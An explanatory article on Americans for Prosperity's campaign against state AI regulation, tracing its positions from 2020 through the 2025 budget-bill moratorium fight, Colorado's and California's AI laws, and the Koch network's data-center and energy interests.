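# Americans for Prosperity and the 2025 push to preempt state AI laws

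## Americans for Prosperity and its technology positions before 2025

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) is a libertarian-conservative advocacy group in the United States and the main political organisation in the network built by the industrialist brothers Charles and David Koch. It campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, both in Congress and in the states. In 2025 it began campaigning to keep the states from regulating artificial intelligence. In March it asked the White House to promote a moratorium on AI rules, and it then backed a provision in the federal budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In 2026 AFP led a coalition that asked Congress to override state AI laws temporarily.

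AFP had been taking positions on AI since 2020, and these included most of the arguments it made later. The one exception is that in May 2024 AFP was still defending the states' role against Congress.

### Structure and money

AFP grew out of Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group that the Kochs helped set up in the 1980s. Internal rivalries split that group into AFP and FreedomWorks in 2004. AFP files taxes as a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation. Such a group may lobby, and it may campaign in elections if it spends no more than half of its budget on politics. It does not have to name its donors, as FactCheck.org's *Americans for Prosperity* (2023) explains.

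In 2024 AFP took in $223.7 million and spent $201.4 million, according to the tax filing reproduced on Siviq's nonprofit-records page, *Americans for Prosperity*. Revenue had roughly doubled in two years. AFP reported 616 employees and about $55 million in advertising costs. It paid another $22 million to a canvassing contractor and nearly $20 million to i360, the network's voter-data company. The filing lists costs by type, not issue, so it doesn't show how much AFP spent on AI. It also covers the year before the campaign against state AI laws.

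Several related organisations have names or staff that are easy to mix up with AFP's:

- AFP Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity. Gifts to it are tax-deductible, and it may not campaign for candidates. It publishes research, comments on proposed federal rules and sues for government records. It is small: ProPublica's *Americans For Prosperity Foundation* puts its 2023 spending at $9 million.
- AFP Action is a political committee that raises and spends money on elections.
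- Stand Together is the umbrella name for Charles Koch's nonprofits. Ballotpedia's *Stand Together Foundation* traces it to the Seminar Network, which Koch founded in 2003 and which took its present name in 2019.
- Koch, Inc., formerly Koch Industries, is the company. It started in oil refining and now has, among much else, a data center business.

The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog hostile to the Koch network, found from 2023 tax records that two Stand Together bodies had supplied 92% of AFP's budget, more than $170 million. AFP and the two bodies have offices in the same building in Arlington, Virginia. In 2024 AFP paid $55.9 million to Stand Together Communications, the network's in-house public relations firm. AFP and AFP Foundation lend each other employees under service contracts, and one analyst, James Czerniawski, signed texts on AI for both.

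Koch, Inc. is indirectly linked to AFP through money and personnel. In 2022, the company transferred $4.3 billion of stock to a nonprofit called Believe in People, which gave $213 million to one of AFP's two main funders, according to the Center for Media and Democracy. FactCheck.org reports that the company also gave $25 million directly to AFP Action in 2023, and that AFP's chief executive, Emily Seidel, used to work for the company's public affairs arm. A company spokesperson has said that the Koch companies do not direct AFP's activities, and tax filings could not confirm or refute this.

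### How AFP works on lawmakers

Americans for Prosperity says it has 36 state chapters and four million "advocates" across all 50 states, and that it knocked on more than 14 million doors in 2024. Time (2024) also documented the door-knocking, reporting during that year's campaign that the network's staff and volunteers had already knocked on more than five million doors for Senate candidates.

*Stimulating Economic Growth* (2025), Americans for Prosperity's pitch to donors on extending the 2017 tax cuts, gives the most detailed account of how AFP turns this reach into pressure on Congress. AFP reported nearly 1,000 meetings on Capitol Hill and set a target of 1,500. It planned to bring hundreds of trained activists to Washington, spend more than $10 million on digital advertising, and back both with door-knocking and phone calls in the districts of wavering members. It also promised to publicise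 how members voted, to credit those who held firm and embarrass those who did not. It does this formally through key vote alerts, which warn members before a vote that AFP will record the result in its public scorecard, where activists and donors can look it up.

This plan says little about AI. The prospectus leaves the subject largely to an ally, the Abundance Institute, to which "key lawmakers and staff" were supposedly turning for guidance on AI regulation. A fundraising document is weak evidence of influence, but decent evidence that taxes were the priority at the start of 2025.

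### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd Rule

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also pass a statute that bars states from regulating a given subject. Federal rules usually replace the state ones, but sometimes Congress preempts state rules without replacing them, as when it deregulated air fares in 1978 and barred states from regulating them too.

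Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by a simple majority. Most contested bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, but reconciliation, created by a 1974 budget law, limits how long the debate can last. Republicans used it to pass the 2017 tax cuts and planned to use it again in 2025.

The Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, prevents a majority from adding unrelated policy to this kind of budget bill. Any senator may object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only as a side effect of its real purpose. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. This makes it difficult to include a ban on state AI laws in a budget bill.

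### From advice for tech firms to a fight over AI rules

The Koch network set out its general position on technology in January 2020, when Stand Together published principles for technology companies. As Brody reported in *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (2020), the principles asked companies to look after users' data, publish clear policies on its use and be open about problems. They also urged companies to refuse the government access to encrypted devices and resist pressure to police political advertising. Some companies and trade groups were willing at the time to accept light rules on privacy and AI to head off heavier ones. Jesse Blumenthal, Stand Together's vice president for technology, thought this conceded too much.

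AFP was friendlier to legislation that September. In *AFP Endorses Bipartisan Efforts to Maintain America's Leadership in Tech* (September 29, 2020), the group backed the AI in Government Act and the American COMPETE Act. It wanted the government to use AI ethically and accountably, and agencies to have the expertise to manage that use. Its analyst Billy Easley II also argued that the country must not lose an AI race. The endorsement is more consistent with Blumenthal's position than it may seem, because neither bill told private developers what they could build.

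Among other things, President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on military supply, to make private AI developers share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AFP objected the same day in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023). Czerniawski accused the White House of copying Europe's "abysmal tech policy strategy", though he approved of the order's attempt to bring in more highly skilled workers.

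AFP Foundation challenged the order's legal basis. It requested government records in November 2023 and sued on January 26, 2024, according to a chronology on Americans for Prosperity's website. At the time of the request, its analyst Thomas Kimbrell argued that any regulation of AI should come from Congress through legislation. His statement is still posted under Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation* heading.

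In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee took up three bipartisan bills on AI in elections. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated audio and images of federal candidates. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875) would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially generated. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897) would have provided for voluntary guidelines for election offices. Supporters such as the Campaign Legal Center saw the bills as a response to a threat to democracy (*CLC Letter of Support for Senate Markup of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, 2024).

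AFP opposed all three. Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024), in *Testimony*, made their strongest case against the ban. They argued that "materially deceptive" was so vague that it might cover a fundraising email with a candidate's wrinkles smoothed out, and that candidates could use the bill's new right to sue to tie up rivals in court and silence bloggers. They added that the disclaimer would take up much of a ten-second ad. These are serious free-speech objections that do not depend on any view about AI.

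Czerniawski and Blackburn's case against the third bill is harder to reconcile with AFP's record, because the bill concerned government's own use of AI, which AFP in 2020 had wanted handled carefully. They argued that the Election Assistance Commission was already publishing the kind of guidance the bill called for. They also feared that voluntary guidelines would become demands, and noted that the day after Biden signed his order, the commerce secretary had spoken of holding AI companies to their voluntary commitments.

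Near the end of their testimony, Czerniawski and Blackburn wrote that the bills were a federal intrusion into "an area of law largely handled by the states", an objection that reads oddly after the 2025 push to preempt state AI laws. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills* (2024) records that the committee's chair, Amy Klobuchar, was arguing the reverse, that the country could not rely on "a patchwork of state laws and voluntary commitments". AFP and its allies later used "patchwork" for differing state AI laws that a national company must follow all at once. The objection is one sentence in a long submission, so it is limited evidence of AFP's views. It was also weak, since two of the bills amended a federal campaign law that Congress had passed in 1971. Still, AFP used federalism here as a supporting argument against a rule it disliked for other reasons.

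The committee passed the bills. The League of Women Voters (2024) and more than 50 partner organisations pressed for a quick floor vote, but none of the bills became law. In September AFP also asked the Federal Communications Commission to drop a proposed rule on AI in political ads.

### Shown harms and predicted ones

These positions all reflect the view that existing law should deal with AI first, that government should act against harms that have already occurred, and that rules based on predictions will do more damage than the predicted harms. Czerniawski and Blackburn even considered the slowness of Congress a virtue, because it leaves room for uses nobody has thought of yet.

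Their main example was a set of robocalls in January 2024 that imitated Biden's voice and told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the state's primary. Within three weeks, investigators had found the source and the Federal Communications Commission had ruled that an existing telephone law covered AI voices. This is a good example of applying an old law to a new technology, but it also shows the limit of that approach, because the primary was already over and enforcement could not help anyone who had stayed home. That may be tolerable for a robocall, but the case for acting earlier rests on harms that are much larger or cannot be undone.

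Americans for Prosperity mostly ridiculed such warnings about AI. Its *News round-up* newsletter from November 2023 compared fears about AI to old panics over telegraphs, novels and bicycles, and cited the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu's requirement that people get police permission to own a typewriter. It also highlighted a White House aide's remark that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI. The newsletter did acknowledge "genuine concerns" about how people could use AI.

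The sharpest statement is a post Czerniawski signed for AFP Foundation, published on the Americans for Prosperity (2024) website. He warned the United States against giving in to "the doomer vision" of AI, using a mocking name for people who expect the technology to end in catastrophe. He also quoted an ally, Brian Chau of the Alliance for the Future, who spoke of well-funded "extremists" and of billionaires "kept up at night by science fiction". He did make a real argument about power: a government that controls AI development could suppress speech before anyone hears it. But neither text explains why a specific route to disaster, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, is unlikely or why existing law would be enough. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) was as brusque about California's SB 1047, calling it "extraordinarily bad". The 2024 bill would have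 made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that were developing the most advanced models or held very large computing clusters. The proposal showed the disagreement most clearly because it would have restricted nothing. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, its purpose was national security. The bureau planned to add the requirement to its existing rules for surveys of the industrial base (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

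Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for complete withdrawal of the AI reporting rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency, so the government had no justification for using the Defense Production Act, and that open-ended reporting would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also worried about the burden, but recommended annual reports instead of quarterly ones.

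Supporters answered that the government cannot judge whether a danger is real if it cannot see what companies are building. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued this and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have answered the objection about legal authority. The Institute for Law & AI explained that voluntary commitments were no substitute for the rule because they let a company choose what to share and when, while the rule carried civil and criminal penalties and let the bureau choose the questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, wanted the rule to go further. Its *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed fuller reporting of red-team results and a confidential channel for employees.

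AFP's position was weakest on how to gather evidence of harm. A policy of waiting for that evidence needs a way to collect it, and the Foundation's announcement offered only collaboration between government and the private sector. Its arguments about legal authority and secrets were stronger, but Congress could have addressed both by statute.

After the November 2024 election, Americans for Prosperity's *The outlook for tech policy in 2025* (2024) welcomed Donald Trump's intention to repeal Biden's order and asked the incoming Republican government for "light-touch" regulation. It also called for a federal data privacy law, "ideally with federal preemption", to replace a patchwork that AFP expected to grow to more than 50 state laws. On AI, it asked for a simpler and clearer regulatory environment and a place for the technology in education, but it did not extend its call for preemption to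 state AI laws.

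## The March 2025 proposal for a pause on AI rules

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 his administration asked the public what should go into a new AI Action Plan. AFP submitted a ten-page response on March 14, written by Czerniawski and Faith Burns, AFP's energy policy fellow. Americans for Prosperity (2025) asked the White House to act as "convener and teacher" and to push for a moratorium that would create a "learning period on AI for Congress and federal regulators". About two months later, House Republicans put the ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill.

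Burns and Czerniawski did not say exactly whose rules would pause. Their sentence could mean that Congress and federal agencies should hold off while they study AI, or that the states should hold off during that study. The surrounding text suggests they meant the states, since most of their complaints are about state bills and their historical precedent is a federal limit on state and local taxes. But they introduced that precedent as protection from excessive "government actions" in general. They also did not define AI or say how long the pause would last or whether states could enforce existing laws.

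These gaps matter because a pause on new federal rules would have changed little in March 2025, with a deregulating administration in office, while a pause on state laws would have stopped most of the AI legislation then under way. A pause on state laws would also have needed an act of Congress, because an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law.

### The argument for a pause

Burns and Czerniawski began by noting that lawmakers in Congress and the states had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024. By mid-March 2025 the tracking service MultiState had found over 800 in the states alone, about 11 a day. AFP concluded that companies were heading for a "massive compliance cost regime".

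But nobody has to comply with a bill, and most bills never become law. Counting bills also treats a proposal for a study committee the same as a proposal to license AI models. AFP discussed only two state measures by name. One had passed but was not due to take effect until 2026, and a governor had vetoed the other. The patchwork of state laws was therefore still largely a prediction. Supporters of a pause can answer that a company designing a product now cannot wait to see which bills pass, and that a few laws in large states would be enough to cause trouble. That is a reasonable argument for acting on predicted harm, but AFP resists acting on predictions of harm from AI itself.

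AFP next argued that AI crosses state borders. This is a strong objection to state laws on how companies build models. A developer cannot sensibly train separate models for California and Texas, so California's rule would in practice apply everywhere, including to people who cannot vote in California. The objection is much weaker against laws on how a bank or an employer uses software to make decisions about people in one state. National insurers and lenders already work under differing state laws, and they can still do so when they use machine learning.

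AFP's worry about competition is sound in principle, because differing rules raise costs and legal advice is a heavier expense for a small firm than for a large one. Burns and Czerniawski did not estimate these costs. Estimates were still missing in October 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado officials had published no figures on what their planned AI rules would cost businesses.

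AFP's complaint about differing rules supports uniform rules but not necessarily a pause, because one strict federal law would end the patchwork as surely as a moratorium would. The case for a pause also depends on AFP's claim that existing laws "can and do apply to AI" in many instances.

That claim is true but incomplete. Fraud is still fraud when software writes the letter, and an employer may not reject applicants by race whether or not a program ranks them. But someone who is turned down for a job may never learn that software was involved, and so has no reason to complain. Rules that require a notice and an explanation are meant to make the older law usable. Existing law is also enforced only after the harm, as it was with the New Hampshire robocalls. The best reply is that lawmakers can fill gaps as real cases expose them. That works for errors a company can correct, such as a wrongly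 refused loan, but not for catastrophes.

Many of the existing laws AFP relied on are state laws on consumer fraud, negligence and discrimination. A badly drafted pause could suspend these laws, which are supposed to make the pause safe.

Burns and Czerniawski acknowledged that Washington had failed to agree on an AI policy, and Congress had passed no general AI law that could replace the state laws. They wanted the administration to work with Congress on one, partly because a later president could easily reverse Trump's orders. Supporters of a pause hope it would give Congress time to write a national law before 50 state systems become entrenched. Opponents expect a pause to make a national law less likely. They argue that state laws are a large part of why companies want a federal one, and that companies that have already won a freeze have little reason to accept new duties. Data privacy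 is a discouraging precedent for both sides, since states had been passing privacy laws since 2018 and Congress had still not passed a general one by March 2025.

Lawmakers also need evidence to learn from during a learning period. If Colorado regulates automated hiring and Texas does not, legislators elsewhere can compare the results. A pause on state laws would end such comparisons. Reports from developers would be another source of evidence, but in 2024 AFP Foundation opposed the federal proposal to require them. Burns and Czerniawski did not set out what Congress should find out, or by when. Supporters can reasonably argue that lawmakers also learn by watching products in use, and that a bad state law does damage while the rest of the country observes it. But without specific questions or an end date, a learning period is hard to distinguish from deregulation.

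### The internet as a precedent

AFP modelled the moratorium on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The act stopped states and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing online commerce twice or more heavily than other commerce. Congress first passed it for three years, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016. The original act also created a commission to study the taxation of online commerce, which was a more organised way of learning than AFP proposed for AI.

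The act is a real example of Congress restricting the states while a new technology grew. Its temporary bar later became permanent, which AFP counted in its favour but which would be unlikely to reassure an opponent of a "temporary" AI moratorium. But the act limited only certain taxes. States could still prosecute online fraud, protect privacy and collect ordinary sales taxes. The closest equivalent today would be a ban on special taxes on AI services. Giving up a tax reduces a state's revenue, while giving up enforcement of a safety or discrimination law may leave an injured person without a remedy.

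Burns and Czerniawski also pointed more broadly to the 1990s, when, they argued, President Clinton understood the importance of keeping government out of the way. His administration did want private companies to lead online, and a 1996 law protected websites from liability for much of what their users post. American internet companies then came to dominate the world market, and many others besides AFP see a connection. But in 1998 Congress also passed a children's online privacy law and a major digital copyright law. States kept legislating too. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. The internet grew under light rules and a fair number of state experiments, which supports AFP's preference for restraint better than it supports a general pause.

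### Colorado and California since 2025

Colorado's SB 24-205 was AFP's best example. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, and it covered software used in important decisions about matters such as people's jobs, housing and health care. It required developers and users of these "high-risk" systems to guard against discrimination, assess the systems' effects and notify consumers. Governor Jared Polis, who shared some of AFP's doubts, warned when he signed the bill in May 2024 that it would create a "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to revise it.

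The revision took two years. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only delayed the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side. A magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). Colorado's attorney general and xAI had jointly asked for the order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and it was not a ruling that the law was unconstitutional.

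On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, but a company must still give notice when software materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, though the company only has to offer this review where it is "commercially reasonable" (Davis Wright Tremaine). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

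Not everyone saw this as an improvement. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, described it as the repeal of "significant portions" of the original. Businesses were also dissatisfied. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, and Crenshaw asked the state to wait at least twelve months after it publishes final rules. The repealed law still figures in national politics. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned it.

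AFP was right that Colorado's 2024 law had serious problems, and the state's politicians came to agree almost unanimously. Although they acted under pressure from a lawsuit that the federal government had joined, they replaced the law before any company had to comply with it, and without a federal moratorium. A broad pause on state AI laws would have blocked the narrower replacement too.

California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down, among other precautions. Burns and Czerniawski objected that the bill would "create a massive bureaucracy". That was an exaggeration by the time the bill passed, because amendments had removed a planned new state division and left a nine-member board.

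AFP credited Newsom for his September 2024 veto, but his reasons differed from AFP's. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and he agreed with its author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. AFP can point out that SB 53 is lighter than the bill it attacked, but it is still a state law on frontier AI, which a moratorium would have prevented.

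### Open models, sandboxes and waivers

Burns and Czerniawski also asked the administration to protect open-source AI, meaning models that developers release for anyone to download and change. They argued that openness spreads the technology and lets people improve it faster, and that restrictions would hurt American competitiveness and might violate the First Amendment. They preferred rules that address particular harmful uses after the fact and treat open and closed models alike. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so punishing misuse later may not contain the damage. They cited a value of over $8 trillion for open source, but that figure comes from a working paper on open-source software in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of open AI models.

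In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some of its rules while a company tests a new product under its supervision. AFP wanted one for AI, modelled on a scheme at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. (Burns and Czerniawski credited the scheme to the first Trump administration but dated it to 2016, before Trump took office.) Burns and Czerniawski did not connect the sandbox to the learning period, but it fits one better than the moratorium does, because the regulator sees what happens when people use the product.

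AFP also endorsed the PIONEER Act, a bill by Senator Mike Lee of Utah that would create an Office of Federal Regulatory Relief inside the White House office that reviews agency rules. AFP maintained that the bill would still preserve the health, safety and financial purposes of regulation. But relief from existing rules is in tension with the argument for the moratorium, which depends on existing law to protect people while lawmakers wait. The more exemptions companies get, the weaker that protection becomes.

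The last model in AFP's proposal was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Burns and Czerniawski wanted a version for AI in health care, and eventually one in every agency. They presented the programme mainly as a success in clearing obstacles for private companies. But the government also spent huge sums on it and ordered vaccine doses before it knew whether they would work, so the programme is poor evidence that deregulation alone would succeed.

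### Power for data centers

About a third of the comment is about electricity. Data centers used roughly 2% of US power, and Goldman Sachs expected their demand to grow 160% by 2030. The average rack, or cabinet of servers, drew 17 kilowatts, more than double the figure two years earlier, and a rack with Nvidia's newest chips might need 120. Georgia Power forecast about 8,200 megawatts of extra demand by the winter of 2030–31, about 2,200 more than it had projected in 2023.

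AFP opposed attempts to restrain this demand and wanted to meet it with more supply. It blamed slow permits and regulators' "precautionary" habit of dwelling on worst cases. Burns and Czerniawski wrote that only one new reactor had gone from licence to completion in the nearly 50 years since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created. They also cited a natural gas pipeline that, after almost a decade of reviews and lawsuits, was more than 90% built but still needed special legislation from Congress to authorise it. They suggested leasing federal land to data centers, though they recognised that water would be a problem in parts of the West.

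They were less definite about who should pay. They described a Georgia bill to make large data centers pay for the power plants and lines built for them, but did not take a side. According to *Why is the Koch's Dark Money Group Trying to Kill Vermont's Data center bill?*, by the advocacy group VPIRG, AFP opposed a Vermont bill that would shield residents from all data center costs and ban on-site fossil fuel generation except in emergencies. VPIRG attributed the opposition to Koch's business interests.

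### Koch's business interests

DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry, made the most developed version of this charge in December 2025. *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* argued that AFP's AI agenda could profit Koch's oil and gas business. Besides the March comment, it cited AFP's $20 million campaign for the 2025 tax and budget law, which cut clean energy tax credits. Burns appeared in an advertisement praising the same law for at least 30 offshore oil and gas lease sales and four million acres of coal leasing. In a petition for faster permits, AFP linked data center growth to new pipelines and to more exports of crude oil and liquefied natural gas. Neither AFP nor Koch, Inc. answered DeSmog's request for comment.

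Koch, Inc. also has a direct stake in data centers. Its real estate arm created the company Edged with the entrepreneur Jakob Carnemark, and Koch lists projects of 96 megawatts in Chicago, 24 in Kansas City and 168 in Atlanta. *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom* (Wiener, 2026), written for the Center for Media and Democracy, reports that by August 2026 Edged owned seven US data centers and had six more proposed or in development. It puts Koch's stake at $15 billion, but that may only be the size of the bids for Edged, which Koch began trying to sell in late July.

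Koch would clearly gain from faster permits for power plants and data centers, but its interest in stopping state AI laws is less clear. A company that owns data centers would lose little from a Colorado rule on hiring software unless such rules slowed the growth of AI as a whole.

DeSmog did not mention Burns and Czerniawski's remarks that some data centers were powering themselves with batteries, fuel cells or renewables, and that small nuclear reactors "might be an option" later. These passing remarks were not endorsements, so they weaken DeSmog's case only slightly. Faster permits would help solar farms and nuclear plants as well as pipelines, which is a stronger point in AFP's favour. But AFP's campaign for the 2025 law went beyond removing barriers to all kinds of energy and specifically celebrated new oil, gas and coal leases.

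None of this shows why AFP took its position. A libertarian group would probably oppose clean energy subsidies and slow permitting however its founder had made his money, and AFP was arguing against AI rules before Koch launched Edged in 2024. The most useful evidence would be a case in which AFP's principles conflicted with Koch's profits. Solar is one small example. Koch owns DEPCOM, which builds solar plants, and advertises on-site solar and batteries to data center customers alongside natural gas, but AFP campaigned for a law that cut solar tax credits. Koch has far more money in oil and gas than in solar, though, so AFP's support for the law could still reflect either its principles or Koch's profits.

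## The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

AFP's March comment had been vague about whom a moratorium would restrain and for how long. The House Republicans' text, which the Energy and Commerce Committee released on May 11, 2025, restrained the states, not Congress or federal agencies, for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, according to the Associated Press.

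### The House version

The moratorium was Section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that Republicans named the One Big Beautiful Bill. TCAI's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the section, which began by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise and secure federal computer systems. Subsection (c) would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Under the wording that DLA Piper published, the ban would have lasted ten years from the day the bill became law. States could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but they could not have enforced them.

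The term "automated decision systems" widened the moratorium considerably. The bill defined it to include software that uses statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result replaces or materially influences a human decision. In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, Steve Elkins, the Democratic state representative who wrote Minnesota's general privacy law, explained that he expected to lose its rules on profiling, even though the law never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Profiling methods range from simple regression to neural networks, and he thought it "silly" to try to define AI for this purpose.

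The exceptions covered laws that made it easier to deploy AI. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, they also seemed to let general laws, such as bans on deceptive practices, apply to AI if they treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. States could charge fees that were reasonable, based on actual costs and equal for both kinds of system. Before the floor vote, Republicans added an exception for laws with criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that they had consulted consumer protection groups and wanted states to be able to prosecute offences such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

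The committee approved the moratorium by 29 votes to 24 on May 14. The Budget Committee voted down the whole reconciliation bill two days later, but Republican leaders revived it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium in the Rules Committee and lost. On May 22 the House passed the bill by 215 to 214.

The House vote was much more about taxes and spending than about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, then said she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had. The vote was close enough that her switch would have defeated the bill.

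The House text would, for example, have limited Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, which was due to take effect in February 2026, after the moratorium would have begun. Colorado's attorney general could not have made a lender check its loan software for discrimination or tell applicants that software had helped decide their cases. The exception for general laws would not have applied, because the act gave the lender duties that it would not have had if a loan officer had decided alone. The exception for criminal penalties would not have applied either, because the act's penalties were civil. An ordinary ban on lending discrimination would have survived if the state applied it equally to people and software.

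Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, thought the moratorium would also stop the state from enforcing people's right to opt out of automated profiling under its privacy act. According to IAPP, he thought the state might still be able to pursue some of the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice if it left the words "automated decision making" out of its case. Governor Polis's spokesman said the governor generally supported a moratorium to give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution".

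### Broadband money and the Byrd Rule

The House version had a problem under the Byrd Rule because stopping Colorado from enforcing a law on loan software does not in itself cost or save the federal government money. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee, presented the moratorium as protection for the $500 million investment, but that money was for the federal government's own computers. Even Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's anti-tax group, which supported the moratorium, thought the House text was unlikely to survive, as it explained in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce’s AI Moratorium*.

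Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version on June 5 that replaced the House's direct override of state law with a funding condition. He attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for bringing fast internet to places that lack it. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure, and states would have to pause their AI laws to receive money.

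The parliamentarian accepted this over the weekend of June 21. By then the text called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still ran for ten years. Axios (2025) reported that the Congressional Budget Office had found small budgetary effects in individual parts of the section. Axios's sources said a new $25 million set-aside for AI infrastructure agreements also helped.

Cruz and his critics disagreed about how much money a state would risk by refusing to comply with the moratorium. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Critics pointed out that he had written it into the existing BEAD statute, where "this section" could mean the entire programme. According to an explainer on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, all 50 states had approved plans and initial allocations but had not yet committed any of the money to the companies that would build the networks,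 and under the new text they could not do so without certifying that they complied with the moratorium.

Divided evenly among 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, and the whole programme to about $850 million each. If Cruz was right that only the $500 million was at stake, Colorado could have given up a modest sum and enforced its act in full, but if his critics were right, enforcing it might have cost the state most of the funding for its broadband plan.

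Both readings posed a problem for the moratorium's supporters. Any state that refused the money would keep its rules, so the patchwork of state laws would survive. California was unlikely to abandon its AI laws for $10 million. The larger threat might have persuaded states to comply, but then it would have been hard to call the pause voluntary.

The parliamentarian also reconsidered, telling Cruz that the revised pause might break the rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*. Cruz issued another revision on June 25 and now described the pause as voluntary. He and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, still had what Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called a "$40 billion disagreement". The parliamentarian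 cleared the provision again within days, so it needed only a simple majority.

### The division among conservatives

Other prominent groups on the right also supported the moratorium. Club for Growth, which campaigns for low taxes and limited government, did not want states such as California and Colorado to "regulate AI to death". Americans for Tax Reform made much the same case as AFP, including citing the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. It also argued, as AFP had not, that a company could not comply with 50 different state laws even if no single one were egregious. The largest business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, supported the moratorium too. AI companies mostly left the lobbying to such associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

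The conservative opposition was broader and included the Heritage Foundation and the House Freedom Caucus, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the groups that turned against the provision. Republican state legislators and attorneys general also objected. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators about "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. He also told AP that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

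Some of this opposition came from distrust of large technology companies, which many conservatives accuse of suppressing their speech during the pandemic and around elections. Thierer considered that animosity the deciding factor. Opponents also had practical reasons. Tutor (2025) argued in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that the moratorium would paralyse state laws to protect children online, including laws against sexual deepfakes. Heritage's Daniel Cochrane agreed with the moratorium's supporters on the need to beat China but disagreed about how.

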